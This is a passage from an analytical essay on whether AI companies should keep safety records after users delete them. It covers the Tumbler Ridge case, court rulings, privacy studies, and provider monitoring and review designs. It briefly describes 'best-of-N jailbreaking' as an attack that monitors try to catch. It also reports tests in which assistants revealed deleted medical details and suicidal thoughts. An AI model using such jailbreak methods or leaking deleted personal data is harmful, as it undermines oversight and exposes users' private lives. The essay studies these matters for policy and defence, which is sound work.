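There is no sign that deletion contributed to the attack. Neither O'Leary's letter nor Bond's account of the lawsuits mentions a deleted conversation, and OpenAI could still give the police information about the attacker's account eight months after banning it. The company knew about the danger in June 2025, but it failed to prevent the attacker's return, and its threshold for telling the police was too high by its own later standard. An exemption would not have fixed either problem, because OpenAI already had the record.

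The case still provides some support for keeping records. If Van Rootselaar had been able to erase her ban record, even a much better detection system would have had nothing to compare with her new account.

Keeping a conversation also allows a company to reconsider an old decision. According to O'Leary's letter, the work on the new referral criteria took place "several months" earlier. If the criteria were in place before 10 February, OpenAI could have applied them to users it had already banned for violence, and might have reported Van Rootselaar in time. O'Leary doesn't mention such a review, which would have required the conversation itself and not just a ban record.

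Even a referral might not have prevented the attack. The police had dealt with Van Rootselaar several times and had apprehended her more than once under mental health law. They might have learned of a plan from OpenAI's report, or the report might only have added to her file.

### Dangers that show only across conversations

The best evidence for the first premise is OpenAI's testing, in which ChatGPT gave safe responses more often when it could take earlier conversations into account. The new referral criteria reflect a similar idea. A user might write about a grudge in September, ask about guns in October and mention a date in November. A reviewer could connect these messages only if the earlier ones still existed.

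Tumbler Ridge is weaker evidence for this premise than it may seem, because the software flagged the first account without information from another. The second account matters more. If its conversations were openly violent, the software should have flagged them too, regardless of what OpenAI knew about the first account. If they looked harmless, the record of the first account could have shown a reviewer what they meant. The RCMP has been examining the second account, but outsiders can't tell which is true unless its contents become public.

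An opponent could reply that more history can also mislead, as with the novelist's repeated flags. Supporters can accept this, because their premise is only that earlier conversations sometimes change what a later one means. But then the provider needs to keep only the facts that would change that meaning. One sentence noting that the man said he wanted to kill a colleague might be enough, without everything else he wrote that month.

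The premise also applies only to dangers that develop slowly. OpenAI and Anthropic can already take up to 30 days to erase a deleted chat, so an exemption matters only if the warning signs are further apart than that. At Tumbler Ridge, eight months passed between the ban and the attack. A ban record kept for a year would still have existed at the time of the attack, but one kept for three months, as at Vinted, would not have.

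One attack isn't enough to determine how long to keep everyone's records. AI companies could estimate this better by measuring the time between the first flag and the last warning sign in the cases they referred to the police.

### Who would delete?

Someone planning an attack has reason to erase the evidence. Threat assessment experts told Mother Jones that perpetrators often get past technology companies' restrictions and keep refining their plans. This supports the second premise only indirectly, because getting past a restriction is different from deleting a record. There seem to be no published figures on how often dangerous users delete their chats.

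A thought experiment can show what such figures would need to look like. In it, every assistant has a button that instantly erases everything about a user, including flags and ban records. Users can press it for free and without giving a reason.

Most people who delete an assistant's memory could be harmless, even if dangerous people have the strongest reason to do it. The man who described an attack might delete his, but so might a teenager embarrassed by a question about sex or a woman worried that her partner reads her chats. The novelist might have finished her book, and the woman who wrote about suicide might not want to be reminded of it.

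The hypothetical assistant in the earlier calculation has 10 million users, of whom 100 will commit serious violence. Suppose 60% of those 100 delete the assistant's memory, but only 5% of everyone else does. The dangerous users are 12 times as likely to delete, yet they make up only 60 of the roughly 500,000 people who do. A company that treated deletion as a warning sign would be wrong about more than 99.9% of the people it flagged.

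An exemption can help only with users the provider has a record of. In the earlier example, the software flagged 80 of the 100 dangerous users. Suppose 60% of those, or 48 people, press the button. Suppose a third of them continue with the same account, a third open a new one, and a third switch to another company's assistant or run a freely available model on their own computer. Suppose also that the provider can link one in four new accounts to the old ones.

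| What the user does after deleting | Dangerous users | Users the provider can still connect to their record under an exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Continues with the same account | 16 | 16 |
| Opens a new account | 16 | 4 |
| Uses another company's assistant or their own model | 16 | 0 |
| Total | 48 | 20 |

The exemption would therefore preserve useful records on 20 of the 100 dangerous users. To prevent any attacks by those users, the provider would still need to notice the danger and respond well.

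The software also wrongly flagged about 10,000 people in this example. If 5% of them press the button, the exemption keeps flags on 500 harmless people, or 25 for every dangerous user it helps with. If reviewers first cleared 90% of the false flags, without clearing any dangerous users by mistake, and the provider deleted the cleared flags, only 50 harmless people would still be flagged, or 2.5 for every dangerous user. An exemption is much easier to defend if it covers only flags that a reviewer has confirmed.

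All these numbers are guesses, and different guesses would change the result. The exemption would achieve very little if most dangerous users moved to another company's assistant, and more if most stayed, perhaps because they were in crisis and not thinking about evidence. But people who aren't thinking about evidence are less likely to delete the assistant's memory, which weakens the second premise.

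A banned user can return only through a new account, so the result depends on whether the provider can recognise it. Van Rootselaar opened a second account and, as far as is known, deleted nothing, so better detection would have helped more than an exemption in her case. If the provider in the example linked three in four new accounts to earlier ones, rather than one in four, it would recognise 12 returning users rather than 4.

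If banned users could erase their ban records, though, the provider would recognise none of them when they came back. The second premise is most convincing for ban records, because erasing one is particularly useful to someone who wants to return. It is less convincing for the conversation itself, because someone who has moved to another assistant can continue planning without deleting their old chats, though they may still want to hide those chats from the police.

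### Does having the record lead to better decisions?

A provider can use a safety record to decide how strictly to respond to a new violation. OpenAI's *Transparency and content moderation* lists past or repeat violations among the factors the company considers when choosing between measures such as a warning and closing an account. If users could erase the record of their violations, each new violation would look like the first, and someone could keep breaking the rules and get only a warning each time.

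Records can also help possible victims. In April 2026, a woman sued OpenAI because she feared that her ex-boyfriend, who had recently left a mental health facility, would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. A judge in San Francisco kept his account blocked and ordered OpenAI to give his chat logs to her lawyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. If he had been able to erase the logs completely, her lawyers might have had much less evidence. Using records as evidence doesn't require the company to predict what anyone will do.

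But companies don't always act on the information they have. The woman's lawyer, Jay Edelson, who also represents Tumbler Ridge victims, said the judge had done in less than a day what OpenAI had refused to do for months. OpenAI said it suspended the account on 8 April, the day before she sued, when it was first informed of the situation. In the Tumbler Ridge case, trained staff reviewed the account and the company still decided not to call the police.

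Companies may also have the wrong incentives. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told NPR that the only people who examine the companies' safety systems are those who profit from them. Lawsuits could make companies take warnings more seriously. But a company that is liable for dangers it knew about might also report the novelist to the police just to protect itself, or keep fewer records so that it knows less.

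A supporter of an exemption can answer that a company can correct a bad rule for using records, as OpenAI did with its referral criteria, but can't recover a record it has erased. This is a fair point, but it makes the third premise conditional, because the record improves decisions only if someone uses it. A provider that wants an exemption should therefore commit to specific uses. It could promise to compare new accounts with ban records and to review recent bans for violence whenever it changes its referral criteria.

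### Less intrusive means

The main alternative to keeping records is to detect danger during the conversation, before the user can delete anything:

1. Software checks each message as the user sends it, and the assistant refuses dangerous requests or suggests help.
2. If the software flags the conversation, a trained reviewer reads it, ideally within hours.
3. The reviewer clears the flag, bans the user or refers the case to the police.
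4. The provider deletes the conversation if the user asks, and keeps only what it needs to enforce a ban.

OpenAI's response in June 2025 broadly followed the first three steps. If the user had deleted the chats a day after the software flagged them, OpenAI could still have had them for up to 30 days, so the deletion would not have changed much. The Canadian bill also relies on immediate detection, because it would require a chatbot to respond to what the user has just written, regardless of earlier messages.

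The Epoch Times' *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* objects that a company can't interrupt dangerous conversations without monitoring all the lawful ones too. This is a serious drawback of immediate detection, but it doesn't favour an exemption. The flags and scores that an exemption would preserve come from the same monitoring, so users would be monitored and also have the resulting records kept.

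Immediate detection can miss a danger that builds up over several months, and reviewers may not read a flagged conversation in time. The Pulitzer Center's reporting on OpenAI's small review team suggests that delays are a problem. If a user deletes a flagged chat and nobody reads it within 30 days, the provider could erase the evidence.

A short extension would solve much of the second problem. If the provider's software had flagged a deleted chat as a serious threat, the provider could keep it until someone reviewed it, but for no more than, say, 60 days. By then it would have to confirm the danger or delete the chat. That deadline would encourage the provider to hire enough reviewers, whereas a two-year limit lets it put off the review while the user's deleted chat stays on file.

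For dangers that develop slowly, short notes like OpenAI's safety summaries could replace the full text of the conversation. If such a note works nearly as well as the text, the fourth premise doesn't justify keeping the text to guide the assistant's replies. The provider may still need the text to handle an appeal or review a referral again. Canada's proposed rule for social networks, which calls for storing data for a year and then destroying it, is a reasonable model for those cases.

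Immediate detection can't replace a ban record. If the man opens a new account and asks an ordinary question, nothing in that message will show that he was banned for describing an attack. The provider still needs a way to recognise him, though a hash of his phone number may be enough.

The woman who wrote about suicide a year ago is in a different position. If she writes about it again, the assistant can respond to her new message without knowing about the old one. A record would help mainly if she asked something that seemed harmless but was worrying in light of her past crisis, such as an ordinary question about her medication. Even then, the provider has a less intrusive option than keeping the record against her wishes, which is to explain what it is for and ask her, when she is well, whether she wants to keep it.

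## The argument for letting users delete

Asking the woman whether to keep her record lets her decide. Opponents of an exemption would let every user decide, including the man the provider banned. They make five claims. Suspicion isn't proof. Fear of a record deters people from seeking help or asking legitimate questions. Companies and courts find new uses for stored data. Old warning signs become less useful over time. And a button labeled "Delete" should do what users think it does.

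Some of the five claims support only a time limit or a smaller record, so someone could accept all five and still want the provider to keep the man's ban record for a while.

### Suspicion without proof

In *S and Marper v United Kingdom* (2008), the European Court of Human Rights considered how long police can keep the DNA of people who have not been convicted. The court hears complaints that European governments have violated human rights. It is separate from the EU's Court of Justice.

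In 2001, English police arrested an 11-year-old boy, known as S., for attempted robbery and a man named Michael Marper for harassing his partner. A court acquitted S., and prosecutors dropped the case against Marper. The police still kept their fingerprints, DNA profiles and cell samples, because the law set no time limit.

The Court rejected the British government's argument that storing the data had no real effect on anyone unless it matched evidence from another crime. It ruled that storage alone interferes with someone's private life, even if only a computer can interpret the data. A classifier's score in an AI company's database is also data of this kind.

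According to the government, its database in September 2005 held about 181,000 profiles that the police might have had to destroy if the law had not changed in 2001. Of these, 8,251 (4.6%) had since matched crime-scene samples linked to offences including 109 murders and 116 rapes. AI companies don't appear to have published comparable figures on old safety flags.

The Court accepted that the larger database had helped fight crime, but noted that the figures didn't show how many matches had led to convictions or had depended on indefinite storage. In most of the cases the government described, the DNA matched a sample already on file. The police could have found those matches with one search and then destroyed the profile.

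The judges unanimously found a violation. They called the policy "blanket and indiscriminate" because it treated minor and serious offences alike, applied to children as well as adults, and had no time limit or independent review. They also worried about stigma, since the police were treating legally innocent people like convicted criminals. The Council of Europe's *S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom* reports that DNA records of innocent people were later destroyed.

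The ruling doesn't bind AI companies directly, because the human rights convention applies to governments. A supporter of an exemption could add that a private company doesn't need a conviction to turn someone away. A bar can refuse to serve a man who threatened another customer, and Cifas's members can record a fraud that no court has considered.

Opponents can reply that an AI company's record can cause a police investigation, which is much more serious than losing access to a bar. The Court's objections would also apply to a company that kept every automated flag for years, regardless of what the flag was for or whether a reviewer had confirmed it.

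But the ruling doesn't give anyone a right to deletion on request. The Court compared England's policy unfavourably with Scotland's, which let police keep DNA from unconvicted adults only in cases involving a violent or sexual offence, and only for three years, which a judge could extend by two. The ruling is therefore a strong argument against keeping the novelist's flag indefinitely, but a much weaker one against keeping the man's ban record for a fixed term.

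The Court's point about searching once could also help AI companies keep fewer records. When software flags an account, the provider could immediately compare the account with existing ban records, have someone review the flag, and delete the flag if the reviewer finds no danger. The provider can't treat ban records this way, because it needs them to recognise accounts created later.

### Fear of being recorded

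A chilling effect occurs when people avoid something lawful because they fear that someone is watching or keeping a record. In *Chilling Effects: Online Surveillance and Wikipedia Use* (2016), Jonathon Penney compared traffic to 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects in the months before and after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance by the US government. Monthly views fell by roughly a quarter within two months.

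In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (2017), Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker studied Google searches in the US and 40 of its trading partners over the same period. Searches for sensitive terms fell, including some health terms that are unlikely to interest an intelligence agency. People may therefore avoid harmless questions as well as suspicious ones.

Both studies compare behaviour before and after a single event, so something else could have caused part of the change. They also concern secret government surveillance, which people may fear more than a company's published retention policy.

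An older experiment is closer to the choice AI companies face. In *Influence of Physician Confidentiality Assurances*, Ford, Millstein and colleagues (1997) randomly assigned 562 teenagers in California to hear a recording of a doctor who promised complete confidentiality, promised confidentiality with exceptions, or made no promise. Of those who heard either promise, 46.5% were willing to discuss sex, drugs and mental health, compared with 39% of those who heard none.

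The exceptions also reduced the share of teenagers who said they would return to the doctor, from 72% among those who heard the unconditional promise to 62% among those who heard about the exceptions. An exemption for safety records would similarly turn "we delete what you tell us" into "we delete what you tell us, except in some cases". But the teenagers were responding to an imaginary doctor, and adults using an AI assistant might react differently.

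*The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (Kwesi, Cao and colleagues, 2026) provides the most relevant evidence on chatbots. The researchers recruited 354 US adults who used chatbots for emotional or social support at least once a month. Each participant imagined chatbots with four of nine privacy controls and rated how each control would affect their willingness to use the chatbot.

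Users rated deleting a conversation, deleting a whole account and anonymous chats highest. The odds of a higher rating were about 60% lower for a switch that turns memory off than for deleting a conversation. Users may therefore care whether the company has the conversation, as well as whether the assistant uses it.

About a third of the participants (116) said that privacy controls, particularly deletion, would let them be more open. One was afraid that honesty about mental health "could lead to the police showing up at your house". But 121 doubted that the controls would work as promised, and 40 expressed both views. Exempting safety records from deletion might not deter people who already assume companies keep everything.

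Deletion is also common among people who aren't planning violence. Among study participants who rated the option to delete a conversation, 46% had already used it to remove emotionally sensitive chats. This supports the earlier suggestion that most people who delete are harmless, though the study recruited people with particularly personal reasons to delete chats.

The study didn't test an exemption, and people in a crisis may not do what they say they would do in an imaginary situation. Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, found that 82% of 300 US ChatGPT users considered chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive, but that users' behaviour didn't match their concerns. A supporter of an exemption could conclude that people will confide in chatbots anyway.

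Even a small deterrent could affect many people, however. OpenAI's estimates imply that more than a million people a week have ChatGPT conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. If an exemption deterred 1% of them, more than 10,000 people a week would keep quiet. Some might talk to a friend or a doctor instead, which could be better for them. Others might tell nobody, and then neither the assistant nor OpenAI's reviewers could respond.

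The number of people an exemption deters depends on what they believe it covers. The woman who wrote about suicide might hesitate to confide in an assistant again if she read only that the provider "may retain data for safety". She would have less reason to worry if the provider promised to delete records of self-harm on request and kept only records of threats to others.

Deterring the man could be useful if it stopped him from getting help with an attack. But he might plan the attack elsewhere, and the provider would lose its chance to notice.

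### A copyright case that reached deleted chats

On 13 May 2025, a US judge ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that users had deleted. The New York Times and other publishers had sued the company for using their journalism to train its models, and they wanted to examine how often ChatGPT reproduced their work. OpenAI had to keep deleted chats about subjects such as a divorce or an illness, although the users who deleted them had no connection with the dispute.

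OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) explains which users the order affected.

| Service | Did the order apply? |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team | Yes |
| API without zero data retention | Yes |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | No |
| API with zero data retention | No, because OpenAI had not stored the data |

OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats ended on 26 September 2025. But in October it was still storing some data from April to September because the publishers continued to demand it. Some of this data dates from before the order, perhaps because OpenAI's servers still held chats that users had deleted in the 30 days before it.

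The publishers also asked to examine a sample of 120 million chats but settled for 20 million, which OpenAI provided in December 2025, according to a Ukrainian-language report by Сизов (2026), *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT*. The sample covered December 2022 to November 2024, so it didn't include the deleted chats that OpenAI had preserved in 2025.

In July 2026, the publishers asked the judge to sanction OpenAI. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that they accused it of deleting ChatGPT logs and of hiding for two years that it had tools to search its data for the publishers' work. They also alleged that OpenAI had already collected about 78 million anonymised conversations to study copyright infringement. If so, the company used people's chats in a way few users would have expected. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs,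 US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in early November the publishers were still waiting for a ruling that could settle much of the case without a trial.

A supporter of an exemption could point out that a right to delete didn't protect users here, because the court overrode it. The preserved chats stayed in a locked system, and there is no sign that anyone misused them. The publishers complain that OpenAI deleted too much, and other people with claims against an AI company, such as the families from Tumbler Ridge, may also need old chats as evidence.

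Opponents of an exemption for safety records can answer that deletion did protect users whose chats OpenAI had already erased when the preservation order arrived. A court can't order a company to preserve something that no longer exists, which is why the order didn't affect customers with zero data retention. An exemption would leave more of users' sensitive conversations on file for future lawsuits on any subject.

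An AI company could also put these records to new uses without a court order. US banks' fraud warnings came to cover mostly overdrafts. Similarly, an AI company might start with records of violent threats and later use them to decide who can buy a subscription or which advertisements to show.

The risk depends heavily on what the record contains. A spouse's lawyer could use the woman's conversation in a custody dispute, and an insurer might want it too. They would learn very little from a hash of the man's phone number stored with an expiry date. So the possibility of new uses is a good reason to delete conversations but a weaker reason to delete a minimal ban record.

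### How long a warning sign lasts

*Scarlet Letters and Recidivism* (2006), by Megan Kurlychek, Robert Brame and Shawn Bushway, used police records of Philadelphia men born in 1958 to study how quickly an old offence stops predicting a new one. Men with a recent arrest were much more likely to offend again than men without a record. After six or seven years without a new offence, the difference was small but hadn't disappeared.

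In *Redemption in the Presence of Widespread Criminal Background Checks* (2009), Alfred Blumstein and Kiminori Nakamura found that the time it takes for a person's risk of another arrest to fall to the level of others their age varies with the offence. They studied about 88,000 people first arrested in New York State in 1980. For each year, they calculated the chance that someone who had not been arrested again by then would be, and compared it with the arrest rate for everyone of the same age.

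For people first arrested at 18, the two rates met after 3.8 years if the arrest was for burglary, 4.3 years if it was for aggravated assault and 7.7 years if it was for robbery. For people first arrested for robbery at 20, the rates met after only 4.4 years.

Risk also falls over time among people who have committed very serious offences. Hanson, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *High-Risk Sex Offenders May Not Be High Risk Forever*, combined data on 7,740 sexual offenders. In the high-risk category, 22% committed another sexual offence within five years of release. Among those in the same category who had already gone ten years without reoffending sexually, 4.2% committed another sexual offence in the next five years.

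Anthropic keeps scores for up to seven years. People arrested for robbery at 18 took only slightly longer than that to become no more likely to be arrested than others their age. A score may come from a single message that no person has read, so there is little reason to think it stays informative for nearly as long as a robbery arrest.

Still, nobody should turn these figures directly into a retention period for conversations, for several reasons:

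- The studies begin with an arrest or conviction. A flag may not follow any offence, and many flagged users were never dangerous, so they have no raised risk to lose.
- Criminologists can look for new arrests across a whole state. A provider sees only what happens on its own service, so a user with no new flags might have changed his ways, switched to another assistant or learned to avoid the classifier.
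- Most new arrests are for fairly common crimes. A decline in the risk of burglary says little about how quickly someone might abandon a plan for a mass shooting.
- The studies measure averages, and a company may be most worried about a few people who don't follow them.

Supporters of an exemption can reasonably object to the last two points. If the possible harm is a massacre, even a small remaining risk might justify keeping a phone number. A rule that deleted ban records after six months because "risk declines" would have failed at Tumbler Ridge.

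But this is an argument for choosing a long enough period, and opponents can fairly ask the provider to justify the one it chooses. As a signal ages, its likelihood ratio in the earlier calculation moves towards 1, and at 1 the signal provides no information. Social networks already accept something similar when they let strikes expire.

The study of veterans with suicide flags is more directly relevant to the woman. The veterans' risk fell sharply within a year, so her record could lose much of its value long before the man's ban record does, although her risk might remain above average.

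The decline in risk over time is a reason to make records expire automatically, which also protects people who never think to ask for deletion. But it doesn't explain why users should be able to delete a record the day after a crisis, when the record is most informative.

### What users think "Delete" means

Many users don't understand what an assistant remembers, so they can't easily tell what deletion removes. For *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 Chinese users. Some thought an assistant's memory lasted only for one conversation, while others thought the company added everything they wrote to the model's training data, where it might stay permanently.

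A larger survey of regular AI assistant users in the UK found similar confusion. Many of them were mistaken about what deleting their data would do, according to a summary in *Beyond PII* (2025) of *Hoovered up as a data point* by Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues (2025). *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) reports that some women in a US study of chatbots and reproductive health thought they could erase their data by typing "Delete" into the chat. Participants also suspected that companies might keep backups.

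In *What should AI forget?* (2026), Xu, Ding and colleagues collected 179 incidents from 146 Americans who had told an assistant something and later wanted it to forget. Several had deleted the information or asked the assistant to forget it, but weren't sure it was "truly gone". Others had done nothing because they didn't know what would work. The researchers sought out people with such experiences, so the study can't show how common those experiences are.

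Users also have to find the information before they can delete it. Garimella, in *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, analysed 12,112 memories from 766 ChatGPT users and found signs that the user had asked for the memory in only 0.6% of them. Dash and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, found that ChatGPT had created 96% of memories without a detected command. Someone who doesn't know a memory exists may delete the conversation and assume nothing remains.

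#### Assistants that repeat deleted facts

The strongest evidence that deletion falls short of users' expectations comes from *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026), which tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and the companion app Replika in June and July 2026. The researchers invented two people with unusual personal details, which the assistants were unlikely to guess, and told the assistants about them over many conversations. They then deleted all the memories and chats and tried to get the assistants to reveal the details.

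All five assistants still revealed information, on average in 2.1% of attempts for Claude, 3.7% for Gemini, 10.4% for Copilot, 15.4% for Replika and 17.8% for ChatGPT. The information included medical conditions and sexual orientation, and Replika revealed an invented user's suicidal thoughts.

A language model graded the answers, so grading errors might partly explain the lowest rates. The results also come from only two invented people. But ChatGPT's rate is too high to dismiss on those grounds. OpenAI allows itself 30 days to erase data, which is at most a partial excuse because ChatGPT was repeating the information, not just storing it.

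The test shows why a user might doubt a company that promises to use a safety record only in rare cases. The company should make ordinary deletion work before asking users to trust it with exceptions. The test concerned user memory, not safety records, so it doesn't show that the companies were keeping the details for safety.

#### Would a better label be enough?

Supporters of an exemption say the company could avoid this confusion by labeling the button accurately. Instead of "Delete everything", the label could read "Delete, except records of serious threats, which we keep for one year". If users know about the exception in advance, the company isn't misleading them.

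A better label would help, but people often misunderstand accurate descriptions. Kwesi and colleagues based their descriptions of privacy controls on the apps' own wording, and some participants still got them wrong. One thought that processing data locally meant continuing a conversation on another device. Similarly, the woman might think "serious threats" included what she wrote about suicide.

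The provider could avoid some of this by telling each user which records remain. After the woman deleted her chats, it could tell her "We have no remaining records about you", if that were true. It could tell the man that it had deleted his chats but would keep a record of his ban until a stated date.

Jarin and colleagues suggest a standard they call functional deletion. Nobody should be able to retrieve deleted information through the assistant, and it should no longer affect the assistant's answers or actions. A ban record would meet this standard if the company stored it separately and used it only to check new accounts, but a safety summary that still made ChatGPT more cautious would not.

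Functional deletion is easier to test than complete erasure, because outside researchers can question the assistant but can't inspect a company's servers. But the participants who preferred deletion to a memory switch may want the data gone from the servers too, and functional deletion alone would not stop a court from ordering the company to hand over the data.

### The recovered woman and the banned man

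The woman has the stronger case for deletion on request. People like her may stay silent if they expect a permanent record. This matters more in her case than the ruling on DNA because nobody suspects her of anything, though a record of a past crisis could still stigmatise her. Her conversation would also be useful to people with no interest in her safety, and after a year it is probably much less useful as a warning.

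If a user deletes the record of her safety risk, the assistant could be less helpful to her in another crisis, but most of the harm would fall on her. The provider has little reason to think it knows better than she does what she will need in a year.

The man's case is weaker because a mistake by the provider could harm someone else. A reviewer has confirmed that he described an attack, though this doesn't prove that he would have carried it out. If he could delete the ban record, his target would have no say in that decision.

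Opponents' arguments still mean that the provider can reasonably keep only a record of his ban, not his whole conversation. The record should expire on a date the provider can justify, and he should know the record exists. If a reviewer later accepts that he was describing a scene from a film, the provider no longer has a reason to keep the record and should delete it before it expires.

The only remaining argument for letting a banned user erase even a small, temporary record of his ban is that he could use another company's assistant anyway. That makes the record less effective, but it doesn't give him a strong reason to have it erased.

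## Who should see the retained record

A small, temporary record of the man's ban does him little harm if only the software that checks new accounts can read it, but he could lose his job if his employer saw it. A provider that wants an exemption therefore has to decide who can read each record, as well as how long to keep it. Most readers of a record need much less than the full conversation.

### The assistant and automated monitors

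The assistant can use a record to change its answers. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), OpenAI announced on 30 October 2026 that ChatGPT will be more cautious about sharing information that could be misused when someone's recent chats contain warning signs of violence. OpenAI also plans to let ChatGPT end conversations in which someone fixates on violence. ChatGPT might then refuse to tell the novelist about a poison it explained last month.

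An assistant that has read a record can also repeat it, as Replika repeated an invented user's suicidal thoughts in the test by Jarin and colleagues. If the woman who wrote about suicide lent her laptop to her son and he asked the assistant what it knew about his mother, the answer could include her crisis. The provider could reduce this risk by having separate software read the record and give the assistant only an instruction, such as "Don't discuss lethal doses in this conversation". The son might still guess something from the refusals, but the assistant would have no history to reveal.

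Automated monitors are programs that search conversations for misuse without taking part in them. They can also compare conversations. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave Axios the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software, then later asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. Anthropic gives the example of "best-of-N jailbreaking", in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a request, hoping one will work. The pattern is easy to notice across hundreds of requests, though any one of them may look like an ordinary refused request.

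Monitors read everyone's conversations, and their alerts determine which ones people open. Some users may mind a program reading their chats less than a person doing so. Houze's example could also describe a normal week for the security researcher. A monitor should therefore pass on only the passages that caused the alert and a little context, unless a reviewer has a reason to ask for more.

### The provider's reviewers

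A reviewer can clear a mistaken flag, close an account or refer a case to the police. Reviewers also learn things that strangers may never have told anyone. In the Pulitzer Center's report on OpenAI's review team, a woman called Sarah recalls feeling as if she read people's diaries for a living.

Anthropic has described how it controls access to the prompts and replies that business customers must let it store when they use its most capable models:

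1. By default, nobody at Anthropic can read the stored conversations.
2. Staff can open a conversation only through a controlled route, for example after the company's software has flagged it for potential harm.
3. Only a small set of approved reviewers can use that route.
4. The system records each access in a log that the reviewers can't suppress or change.
5. The system deletes the data after 30 days unless a flag or a legal duty extends the period.

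The log matters because people who can open sensitive files sometimes do so out of curiosity. In February 2026, British Columbia's privacy commissioner announced that 36 healthcare workers were responsible for 71 snooping incidents after the deadly attack at Vancouver's Lapu Lapu Day festival, according to OIPC's *Newsroom*. An AI company's reviewers would face the same temptation whenever a user appeared in the news. A reviewer can't hide an entry in Anthropic's log, but someone outside the review team still has to check it and ask why the reviewer opened the file.

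Anthropic also lets eligible organisations add their own access logs and encrypt their data with keys they manage. Consumers could benefit from a simpler version, such as a message telling the novelist that a reviewer opened one of her chats on 3 May to check a flag.

Users in the EU may already be entitled to this information. In 2023, the Court of Justice considered the case of an employee and customer of a Finnish bank who wanted to know which colleagues had looked at his data. The Court ruled that he could learn when and why they had looked, but generally not their names.

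Having few reviewers protects privacy but causes delays. In the earlier example, the software flags about 10,080 users. At ten minutes per user, reading all the cases would take one reviewer 1,680 hours, or 42 working weeks. Five reviewers would need more than eight weeks, and by then the provider could have erased the chats users had deleted. Ten reviewers could just finish within 30 days. A provider that wants fewer people to read users' chats therefore also needs software that flags fewer harmless users.

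### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

On 19 August 2026, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, a system meant to detect misuse without letting the company's staff read any of the text. It is for eligible business and API customers. People on consumer ChatGPT plans, including paid ones, can't get it.

The system works as follows, according to OpenAI:

1. The customer stores its conversations on infrastructure that it controls. In a version still in development, OpenAI stores them, encrypted with keys that only the customer has.
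2. Automated software compares related interactions and looks for patterns of misuse.
3. If the software finds a risk, the customer receives the full alert. OpenAI receives only the category and severity.
4. OpenAI decides whether to take action.
5. The customer can investigate the alert in its own systems. If it wants to appeal, it can choose to send OpenAI the relevant text.

Software normally has to decrypt a conversation to analyse it, so the system also needs to protect the text during the analysis. Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that builds this kind of infrastructure, discusses suitable techniques in *Improving Safety with Privacy*. One technique, confidential computing, runs a program in a sealed part of a computer that even the computer's operator can't look into. Another, remote attestation, lets the customer check which program is running there before giving it a key. Tetali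 lists software updates as one difficulty, since each update replaces the program the customer checked. OpenAI's announcement doesn't specify which techniques Private Safety Processing uses.

OpenAI planned to start the rollout and publish a technical paper in September 2026. By early December, there was no obvious public sign of either, so outsiders couldn't check how well the design protects the text or how often its alerts are wrong.

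In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, says Anthropic wants enough content to investigate a case itself, whereas OpenAI wants to hold only the alert and leave the case with the customer. He considers OpenAI's design feasible but expects alerts to be hard to verify. He also points out that no system can detect behaviour over time without retaining some information.

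#### Appealing to a company that can't read the evidence

Suppose the security researcher's employer uses OpenAI's API, and OpenAI suspends the employer's access after receiving an alert with the category "cyber misuse" and the severity "high". OpenAI's staff can't tell whether the alert was right, but the employer has the conversation and the contract that authorised the researcher's work. If the employer sends both, OpenAI can judge the case on better evidence than the chat alone.

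This depends on the employer being honest. A customer that was planning an attack could edit the conversation before sending it, or leave out the worst part. OpenAI could guard against this by having the software record a hash of each interaction that led to an alert, protected by a secret random value. If the customer changed a word, the text would no longer match its hash, and if it left out an interaction, one hash would have no matching text. OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention such a check.

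An innocent customer may also be unable to share the text. A law firm, for example, might have to choose between breaking its clients' confidentiality and accepting a wrong decision. OpenAI and the firm could agree on an independent expert who reads the conversation and reports only whether the alert was justified.

The design also makes it harder for OpenAI to measure its errors, because it can read a conversation only if the customer chooses to share it, and customers who broke the rules have little reason to share it. Anthropic keeps the text, which makes checking easier but exposes every customer's data to a possible leak or court order.

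Private Safety Processing would be a poor model for the case of the man who described an attack. He is a consumer, so there is no employer to investigate the alert. If he held the only readable copy of the conversation, OpenAI would have to decide whether to call the police knowing only a category and a severity level.

### The user

Article 15 of the GDPR lets people ask a company whether it holds data about them and obtain a copy. The company must also explain why it uses the data, who receives them and how long it expects to keep them. The right covers flags and scores linked to a user's account. The copy must not harm other people's rights, so if a friend had reported the user, the company could remove the friend's name.

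OpenAI received 1,633,986 access requests worldwide in 2024 and denied 534, according to its *California privacy rights reporting* (2026). But its figure for completed requests includes partly completed ones, and Canadian regulators couldn't tell whether its exports were complete. OpenAI is less willing or able to delete data than to provide a copy, leaving about 1.7% of deletion requests uncompleted, compared with 0.03% of access requests.

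The right of access helps only people who think to use it, and the novelist has no reason to ask about a flag she doesn't know exists. When a reviewer confirms a violation, the provider could tell her which rule it involved, when the record expires and how to appeal. She could then explain her book while the provider still has the murder scene. If a reviewer clears the flag, the provider can delete it without notifying her.

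A notice can also cause harm. If the provider emailed the woman about a record of her suicidal thoughts, a controlling partner might read the email. The provider could instead send an email that mentions only an account update and put the details behind a password in her account.

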